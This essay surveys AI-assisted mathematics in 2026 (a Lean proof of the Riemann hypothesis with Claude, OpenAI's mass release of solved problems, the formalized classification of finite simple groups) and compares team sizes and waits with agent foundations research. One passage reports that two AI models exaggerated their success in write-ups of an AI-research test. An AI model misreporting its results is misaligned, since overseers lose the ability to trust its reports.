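| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May (refuted) | 80 |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | October (proved) | 24 |

### What the Riemann hypothesis asserts

Prime numbers thin out in a regular way. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes below a million, while the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large the error in this estimate can get.

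In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. The sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number splits into primes in only one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and studied its zeros, the points where its value is 0. Some zeros are easy to locate, and the rest lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1.

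A zero with real part b adds a wave of height roughly xᵇ to the count of primes. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in the strip has real part 1/2, which would keep the error close to √x. Any zero off this line would have a mirror image on the other side, and the one on the right would add a wave higher than √x. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis therefore gives the tightest possible control over the count of primes.

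### Three months before the proof

In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

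On 6 October OpenAI published a proof that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the critical strip, where real parts lie between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin sliver, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The result limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving this much without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

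According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast that October that the problem needed something beyond current AI. He predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

### How the proof works

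The proof uses a strategy from an easier version of the hypothesis, which concerns equations over finite number systems. In 1969 the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove cases of that version. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

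Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and there is no standard way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found a place in number theory where they might work again. Claude then found most of the remaining argument. It replaced repeated roots with long chains of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. These functions belong to the same broad family as the modular forms in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Studying primes up to x requires a chain of about √x lifts.

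*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the argument ends. The hard part, which uses the chains, bounds certain sums over the primes by x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be any small positive number. The bound holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y.

If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, that zero would add waves with a height of roughly x^0.6 to the sums. If ε is 0.01, the ceiling is x^0.59. When x is around 10³⁰⁰, the waves would be about a thousand times as high as the ceiling, so the zero can't exist. Choosing a smaller ε excludes zeros closer to the line, so the argument rules out every zero to the right of 1/2. By symmetry, there are none to the left.

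In March, Tao expected a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, reports that no new type seems to have been necessary. But adapting Stepanov's strategy to whole numbers was a new connection. The strategy did not exist for the first 110 of the 167 years, so mathematicians lacked this tool for most of the time the problem was open. Alpöge's final effort with Claude took months.

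### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released a four-page announcement and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. People had to check that the code compiled, contained no hidden assumptions, and proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar-looking statement.

They finished within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Volunteers then ran the proof through several checkers by different authors, in case one had a bug. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

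The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on university computers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the result depends on 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas and on no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

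Nobody fully understands the accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet, and understanding it will take much longer. By contrast, the readers who found the gap in Wiles's argument for Fermat's Last Theorem had to understand the argument first. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the length of the Riemann proof at more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen of the proof's main ingredients. A shortened proof appeared three days later.

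### From one conjecture to hundreds

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, most points have twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanted neighbours, which makes about 6n pairs. Other spacings give even more pairs, but the average number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that the same holds for every arrangement.

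OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to that point, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

Five months later the company released 722 papers at once. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the papers covered 372 groups of results. Leech and his co-authors give the shares from which these approximate numbers follow:

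| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of results | 372 | 9% of the problems tried |
| Problem fully solved | 234 | 63% of the groups |
| Special cases solved | 100 | 27% of the groups |
| Complete proof in Lean | 156 | 42% of the groups |

Some other groups have a partial Lean version. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) puts the share with at least some formalization at about 60 percent. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems. Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 within a day.

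A typical result took the equivalent of three hours on OpenAI's most expensive ChatGPT plan. Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000, although the result on the zeta function took far more. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent $0.4 million to $4 million on the 4,000 problems, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per group of results, which is comparable to a mathematician's salary for a few weeks.

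Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples. Most of the rest were general proofs, so the model did more than find exceptions to false conjectures. The release also covered 90 (18 percent) of the 500 problems that language models had ranked as the most important in mathematics for ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). That share is twice the success rate on all the problems tried, so a problem's importance was a poor guide to whether the model could solve it.

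### Thirty-two problems in six months

Companies choose which successes to announce, so a count based on a fixed list is more informative. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and took the top 100. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of these in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were resolved in any year.

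AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years implies about 0.3 solutions among 100 problems in six months. The actual number was 32, roughly a hundred times as many. At the old rate, that many solutions would have taken about 65 years.

The older figures were roughly right about the past. Fewer than 32 of the 100 problems on the list were solved in 34 years, which is less than 1 percent a year and agrees with both historical estimates. The figures failed as forecasts because extrapolating from them meant assuming that the rate depended only on the problems, when it also depended on who was working on them and with what tools. Any forecast made in 2025 from a list of past conjectures would have had the same fault.

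The new rate may not last either. Laboratories had good reasons to try the most famous problems, and the ones they solved were presumably the easiest for AI. OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of the problems it was given. A newer model might solve many of those, or they might need different kinds of ideas.

### What the long waits measured

The Jacobian conjecture had a solution that anyone could have checked decades ago. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move points. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) changes shapes but preserves their areas, and the polynomial rule that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial rule changes area or volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes it.

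Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Confirming it only requires working out the volume factor and finding two different points that the rule sends to the same place. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The conjecture stayed open for 87 years because nobody had searched among the right candidates, and choosing them took some insight.

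Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether any given equation has whole-number solutions. The same question for fractions stayed open. Mathematicians had hoped to describe the whole numbers using equations in fractions, because a program that worked for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody found such a description. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no program can decide the question for fractions doesn't need one, but it relies on two other new results from the October release.

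Sometimes the technique needed to solve a problem had already been published in another field. A favourite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Someone who knew either problem well would have had little reason to read Sauer's work on curvature.

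A few problems were listed as open only because nobody had noticed that they were already solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems that Erdős posed. He and others marked 111 of them as solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of these had been solved years before.

The total wait therefore partly measures where people had looked, though this is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. An AI model has read far more mathematics than any person could, so a problem that takes it three hours may still have been very hard for people. The known proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also enormous, though mathematicians may shorten it, and it uses theory they lacked for most of the wait. A long total wait can come from a missing tool, a missed connection or neglect, and the cause is usually unclear until the problem is solved.

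### Who chooses the questions

All of these problems had been stated precisely before they were settled. For some of Erdős's questions this took work, because he sometimes wrote ambiguously and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, maintains a set of unsolved problems written so that a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody knows whether one exists, but a computer could check a candidate almost instantly. In agent foundations, nobody can write a similar program to check an answer to the question "what is a goal?"

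Mathematics may run short of good open problems. Tao (2026) wrote in September that mathematicians are using up fruitful problems faster than they can replace them. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most invented problems teach nobody anything. Researchers in agent foundations have always had this shortage, with few precise questions whose answers they are confident would matter.

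### Yang–Mills theory

Of the problems AI settled in 2026, the one closest to a problem of definition came from physics. Quantum Yang–Mills theory, in its pure form, describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with the theory since the 1970s, but nobody had proved that it was a consistent mathematical object. Probability was in a similar position before 1933.

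On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The other half, proving that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

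"Well defined" had an exact meaning before the model started. The prize rules require the theory to satisfy axioms at least as strong as certain lists mathematical physicists had drawn up by the 1970s. For instance, the laws must be the same for observers moving at different constant speeds, and two measurements must not interfere if light could not travel between them in time. The model had to construct a theory with these properties, which is hard, but it did not have to decide which properties a quantum theory should have.

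Hilbert gave no such list in 1900 when he asked for axioms of probability, and most of Kolmogorov's work on the problem was writing one. Logical uncertainty falls between the two cases, since researchers had lists of desirable properties but no agreed standard for a solution. Today's AI systems could plausibly take such a list and either construct a method that satisfies it or prove that none exists. This would keep researchers from spending years on bad lists. They would still have to judge whether a method that satisfied a list was a good way to reason, or whether the list had left something out.

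### AI's record on open-ended research

Most evidence on that kind of judgement comes from AI research, where the results are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After they spent thousands of dollars on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method and still fell short of it.

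This test had a clear goal, because anyone could measure how much a training method helped. So vague criteria can't fully explain AI's difficulty with research. One likely reason is that experiments are slow and expensive, so a model can't try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, as it can with steps in a proof.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both results.

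*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task closer to choosing a definition. The best model agreed with experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, someone guessing at random would do that well about 4 percent of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it, although models had become much better at mathematics in the meantime. The human figure shows that experts often disagree too, so the models' poor scores may partly reflect how hard it is to say which proposal is better.

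*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The results above fit that description. If the gap persists, AI will speed up the parts of agent foundations that already look like mathematics and help less with the rest.

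*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) points the other way. The researchers had AI agents work on ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This was real safety research, and the agents had to devise their own approaches. But people had already decided how to measure each fault. "Sycophancy" was once as vague as "goal" still is, and the agents could start only after someone had defined a score for it.

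## Timescales and team sizes across the cases

The table compares the cases so far and adds the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that took about a hundred mathematicians to prove. The last column gives the number of people whose work led towards a solution, where a count exists. A dash marks an entry that nobody can fill in yet.

| Problem | Posed | Precise from the start? | Missing tool | Final effort | Total wait in years | People at the decisive step | People in the surrounding field |
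|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637 | Yes | Ribet's link to elliptic curves (1986) | 8 years | 358 | 2 | More than 20 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Yes | Stepanov's method (1969) | Months | 167 | 1, with AI | Not counted |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1892 | Partly | Feit–Thompson theorem (1963) | About 30 years | 112 | About 100 | The same 100 |
| Axioms of probability | 1900 | No | General measure theory (1915) | 6 years | 33 | 1 | About 25 |
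| Definition of computability | 1917 | No | None obvious | 1 to 4 years | 19 | 7 | About 10 |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Yes | None | Not known | 87 | 1, with AI | Not counted |
| P versus NP | 1971 | Yes | – | – | 55 so far | – | Not counted |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | Yes | Not clear yet | Not known | 24 | None (an AI model) | Not counted |
| Agent foundations | 2014 | Mostly not | – | – | 12 so far | – | About 4 at MIRI, a few elsewhere |

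### Small final teams

Fermat's Last Theorem suggests a pattern in which a large community builds the tools over decades and a few people then complete the proof within about ten years.

The other cases fit the pattern less neatly. Kolmogorov worked alone and took six years, but general measure theory was already 18 years old when his book came out, so a new tool didn't prompt the solution. The people who defined computability also needed only a few years, but they had no large community behind them, and every obvious tool had been available since 1917. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in months, 57 years after Stepanov found his method.

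All four cases involved small teams and short final efforts. The timing of the tools was much less regular, and no one could have used a tool's arrival to predict when an answer would come.

The classification of finite simple groups is the clearest exception to the pattern, because it took about a hundred people decades. The Jacobian conjecture is also an exception because it needed no new tool, and the Unique Games Conjecture is one because no person took the decisive step. P versus NP can't confirm the pattern, since nobody has taken a decisive step yet, although complexity theorists have been building tools for 55 years.

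The table also leaves out failed attempts, such as those of Lamé and Ackermann, who thought they were close to a proof. Most small teams that spend ten years on a famous problem probably fail, so the pattern doesn't show that working this way is likely to succeed.

### How long depends on when one starts counting

The same problem can look quick or slow depending on the dates one chooses.

| Problem | A short count | A long count |
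|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 9 years, from Ribet's theorem (1986) | 358 years, from Fermat's note (1637) |
| Computability | 8 years, from the decision problem (1928) | 62 years, from Cantor's proof about infinite sets (1874) |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 8 years, from a plan for the proof (1972) to its announcement | 114 years, from the first request (1892) to the last papers |
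| Logical uncertainty | 12 years so far, from MIRI's agenda (2014) | About 300 years so far, from Bernoulli |

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the long count is 40 times the short one because it includes the centuries before number theorists had the tools for a proof.

Either count can be useful, but a fair comparison uses the same rule for both problems. Comparing MIRI's 12 years with the 358 years that Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved favors MIRI, because MIRI worked steadily, while hardly anybody was trying to prove the theorem for long stretches of that time. Comparing the 12 years with Wiles's eight is unfair to MIRI, because Wiles started with an exact statement to prove.

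Counting person-years avoids some of this. Four researchers at MIRI over the decade to 2021 make about 40 person-years, and the axioms of probability took about 50 between 1900 and 1933. Both figures are rough, and the first leaves out everyone outside MIRI. By this measure, agent foundations has already had about as much work as the search for the axioms took. If the two problems are equally hard, the field's small size is therefore a weaker excuse for the lack of a solution than it might seem.

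### A proof by a hundred people

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two can follow one another and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break into "simple" groups, somewhat as whole numbers split into primes. The six rotations of a regular hexagon break into a group of two and a group of three, but the five rotations of a regular pentagon are already a simple group.

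In 1892 Otto Hölder wrote that a survey of all the finite simple groups would be of the greatest interest. Each one is now known to belong to one of several infinite families or to be one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Hölder's question was only partly precise. Mathematicians could check whether a given group was finite and simple, but they couldn't state the theorem until the list was complete, and they kept finding new groups into the 1970s. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* gives the usual estimate of the proof's size: more than 100 mathematicians wrote 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles, nearly all of them between 1950 and the early 1980s.

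Two ideas made it possible to divide the work. The first was Richard Brauer's 1954 proposal to study simple groups through their involutions. An involution is a transformation that cancels itself when repeated, such as turning a cube by 180 degrees. Its centralizer is the set of transformations that give the same result whether performed before or after it. Brauer and K. A. Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can contain an involution with a given centralizer. Mathematicians could therefore pick a possible centralizer and work out which simple groups had an involution with that centralizer. Zvonimir Janko did this in 1965 and found a group of 175,560 elements, the first new sporadic group in nearly a century.

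Brauer's method could not handle groups without an involution. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group has an even number of elements, except those in the simplest family, the rotation groups of regular polygons with a prime number of sides. Every group with an even number of elements contains an involution, so the method applied to all the remaining groups.

The second idea was a plan that Daniel Gorenstein presented in Chicago in 1972. He proposed assuming that the list of known simple groups was incomplete and studying the smallest missing one. All smaller simple groups would be on the list, which would limit what the missing group's parts could be made of. Gorenstein split the possibilities into cases. If every case led to a contradiction or to a group already on the list, no group was missing.

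Gorenstein also explained which cases existing papers covered, which were open, and where he expected trouble. A young mathematician could pick one case without mastering the whole subject, and other people could use the result without following its proof. Participants told Remmert and Waldecker that in 1972 his proposal had looked like "a good, but completely unrealistic plan". By 1976 several of them felt the work was nearly over.

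People still had to coordinate the work. Gorenstein assigned tasks and tracked progress, and the group met at conferences and year-long programmes, some of which the US Air Force paid for. The funding was modest. In 1982 Jon Alperin, one of the participants, put it at "a few million dollars maybe".

Dividing the work also made mistakes easier to miss. Mathematicians agreed around 1980 that the proof of the classification was complete, but one large case had only a partial, unpublished treatment. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004. Which step seems decisive depends heavily on how one tells the story, but it would be misleading to single out this last step by two people, because hundreds of other papers were just as necessary.

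A hundred people could share the work in Gorenstein's plan because they agreed on what a finite simple group was and knew what settling each case required. They could not have carried out the plan while still looking for the right definition of a group.

### Checking the classification in 24 days

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. If all of them had worked on each of the 24 days, their work would total about two person-years.

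Before AI, a similar check of the Feit–Thompson theorem alone took 15 people six years, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The report describes another AI system, developed by a team led from Tsinghua University, that formalized this theorem and three others from the classification in about seven months. In early September, one of the system's developers said that a full check of the classification was still a huge distance away, but Axiom announced one in less than eight weeks.

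The division into cases that had helped people in the 1970s also helped the agents, because many of them could work on separate parts at once. Their initial blueprint drew on 139 papers and books. They also found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Axiom had to use a different argument. Mathematicians had been right to trust the classification, although some of the published arguments for it failed.

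As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents started from a proof that people had already found. Its overall plan alone had taken until 1972.

### Mathematicians now work in larger teams

The small final teams of the 1930s partly reflect the habits of the time. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* (2016) found that more than 95 percent of publications by "core mathematicians" before 1950 had a single author, compared with 39 percent after 2000. Gödel, Church, Turing and Kolmogorov would probably have published alone whether or not working alone suited their problems. Their cases are therefore weak evidence that small teams are better at finding definitions.

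The share of solo papers kept falling, from 35 percent of the papers published in 2005 to 26 percent of those published in 2015, while the share with three or more authors rose from 28 to 39 percent, according to *Bibliometric analysis on mathematics, 3 snapshots* (2021). The American Mathematical Society reports in its statement *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* that the number of papers with at least four authors roughly tripled between 1999–2003 and 2009–2013.

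Mathematicians also have more coauthors, on average, than they used to. *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics* (Agustín-Aquino, 2026) reports an average of 8.5 in a random sample of 401 author profiles, compared with 2.9 in Jerrold Grossman's 2005 survey. A few people with very many coauthors raise the average, and half of the sample had three or fewer.

This growth in collaboration has not obviously led to hard problems being solved sooner. The waits that Kang and colleagues measured stayed about the same while joint papers became normal. Larger teams might still have helped if mathematicians were also turning to harder conjectures, but nobody has separated the two effects.

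The trend towards larger teams has recently reversed. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, counted authors on the preprint server arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and several other fields. The share of papers with a single author fell every year from 2015 to 2024 and then began to rise. In the third quarter of 2026 it reached 17 percent, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The share also rose within mathematics. An obvious explanation is that AI tools may now do the work of a coauthor, but Alsudais did not test this.

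### Do small teams produce more original work?

The best-known research on team size is Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. They used about 42 million articles from 1954 to 2014, as well as patents and software. They measured whether a paper drew attention away from the work it built on.

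Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite it together with at least one of its references, and two cite only the references. The disruption index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. An index of 1 means that every later paper cites only the new paper, and −1 means that every later paper cites it together with at least one of its references.

Wu and his co-authors found that the index falls as teams grow. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5 percent most cited papers, but 72 percent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Part of the effect arises because different scientists choose different topics, but nearly two thirds of it remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for subject matter.

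Alexander Petersen and colleagues reported the opposite in 2024, after allowing for the number of references and citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result and traced it to counting citations for only five years. Using about 1.9 million papers, they found that the advantage reappears after ten years or more, because small teams' work takes longer to attract attention.

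In October 2026, Huang and Xie raised a more basic objection in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argue that the index penalizes long reference lists. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite one of them, and larger teams list more references. Using 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose on a new index that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results, from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with at least ten authors.

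Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new index makes almost every important paper look disruptive. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both, so the paper scores at least 0.8 against that reference, however closely it followed the earlier work. Most papers' reference lists contain many little-cited papers, which raise the average score. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 had positive scores on the new one. Among papers with equally long reference lists, those by larger teams were still more likely to have very low scores on the old index.

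Huang and Xie defend their index mainly by pointing out that it picks out prizewinning papers. It ranks a random Nobel paper above a random ordinary one about 97 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the old index in Lin and colleagues' test. But committees also give prizes for developing other people's ideas. Ignoring the minus signs on the old index raises its figure to 89 percent, so the test partly measures importance rather than disruption. The dispute remains open, and neither side has shown that adding or removing an author would change what a team produces.

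### Citations, proofs and definitions

These studies are a poor guide to the cases in the table. Wu and his co-authors left out papers from before 1954 because the earlier data were sparse, so their results exclude the work of Turing, Church and Gödel. Kolmogorov's axioms appeared in a book rather than a paper. Huang and Xie tested their index on six lists of breakthroughs, none of which is for mathematics.

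Citations are also a poor measure of proofs. A proof of an old conjecture can settle the question without drawing citations away from earlier work. Someone who builds on Wiles's proof has good reason to cite Ribet too, which would make the proof look less disruptive. Successful definitions are a different problem, because people soon use them without citing anyone. Few papers that mention a Turing machine need to cite Turing's 1936 article.

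The number of authors on a paper can also be much smaller than the number of people who worked on the problem. Feit and Thompson proved their theorem as a pair, and Aschbacher and Smith, also a pair, closed the last large gap in the classification of finite simple groups. Counting authors would make both results look like the work of small teams, although they were part of one of the largest collaborations in the history of pure mathematics.

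## Whether agent foundations belongs with these problems

MIRI's researchers have often compared their work with past science, but mostly with cases other than Fermat's Last Theorem or the axioms of probability. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called the aim of the research "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

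### The precedents MIRI chose

Soares gives infinity as an example. When he was ten, he could not see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Soares was no longer confused by the age of twenty, because he had learned the ideas of Georg Cantor and later mathematicians. Cantor counted two sets as equally large if their members can be paired off. By this standard, adding eight objects to the whole numbers does not make the set larger, since each number can move up eight places to make room. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, because taking the even numbers away from 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves infinitely many numbers, while taking away every number above 8 leaves eight.

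Soares also mentions Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electricity and magnetism, guided by intuitions he could not express mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put those intuitions into equations. Archimedes solved calculus problems long before anyone could teach calculus as a method. Faraday and Archimedes each had roughly the right idea, but their fields grew quickly only after someone else made it exact.

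The dates are discouraging for a field that needs results soon. Maxwell published his theory in 1865, 34 years after Faraday discovered that a moving magnet can produce a current. Cantor did not prove that some infinite sets are larger than others until 1874. Calculus was developed nearly 1,900 years after Archimedes. If agent foundations resembles any of these cases, its current ideas could be sound and still be decades away from a usable theory.

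Soares concluded that such advances regularly come from small communities. He also expected them to come one after another, because people can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits the second point. Frey relied on Taniyama and Shimura's conjecture, Ribet on Frey's curve, and Wiles on Ribet's theorem. When each step depends on the one before, doubling the number of researchers doesn't halve the time the work takes.

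In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default. He argued that Faraday didn't need to promote his journal and could wait until someone had distilled it. But Maxwell could distil Faraday's ideas only because Faraday had published them. Wiles's secrecy also delayed the discovery of the gap in his proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky cites Claude Shannon's 1950 description of perfect chess as an example of an "unbounded" solution, meaning one that would work with unlimited computing power. A computer first beat the world champion in a match 47 years later, in 1997. MIRI chose its research problems similarly, by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. Faster hardware would not solve such problems, so the difficulty must lie in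 people's understanding. The logical induction algorithm is also an unbounded solution, because it meets the definition of a logical inductor but is far too slow to use.

Shannon only had to describe a method for playing chess, because the game already had exact rules and everyone agreed on what counted as a win. For most of MIRI's 2014 agenda, nobody has written the equivalent of those rules.

The chess example also does not show that an idealised solution has to come first. Companies built today's language models without an agreed definition of intelligence. Soares accepted in 2018 that people could reach human-level AI this way, since evolution produced human minds without any theory of them. He worries about controlling such an AI, because evolution favoured people who had many descendants and people still invented birth control.

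### A dispute about ten years of work

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, published in *Palladium Magazine* in January 2025, is mostly about politics. But some readers discussing it on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued about the record of agent foundations.

The most pessimistic assessment came from an employee of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. This commenter sees real progress in decision theory, logical induction and the work on embedded agency, but doubts that ten years of it have clearly achieved a tenth of what is needed. The commenter would put the chance of success at about 25 percent given a century and the freedom to build the field slowly and shape its culture. The number of people working on AI alignment has grown about a hundredfold, but the commenter thinks this has not helped much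 because most of them have avoided the central problems.

A more optimistic commenter replied that the past ten years look like a reasonable start on a hundred-year project. The evidence included natural latents, early theories of what neural networks learn, and a better understanding of how a mind with limited computing power can extrapolate from old data to new. The commenter wrote that a normal field of this size should be very pleased with that progress, as long as it had no deadline. The commenter also guessed that twenty years of spending on technical AI safety and governance together come to less than one year of spending on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which costs about €1.2 billion a year.

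The two were partly judging different things. Much of the optimist's list is research on neural networks, while the Lightcone employee was discussing only agent foundations. They agree that they would rather find ways to raise human intelligence before attempting the problem, and the optimist considers the lack of time decisive.

A 25 percent chance in a century is not far below the historical rate for famous conjectures. Based on lists of these conjectures, mathematicians have an estimated 45 to 63 percent chance of settling any one of them within a hundred years. If success required two independent results of that difficulty, the chance of getting both in that time would be 20 to 40 percent.

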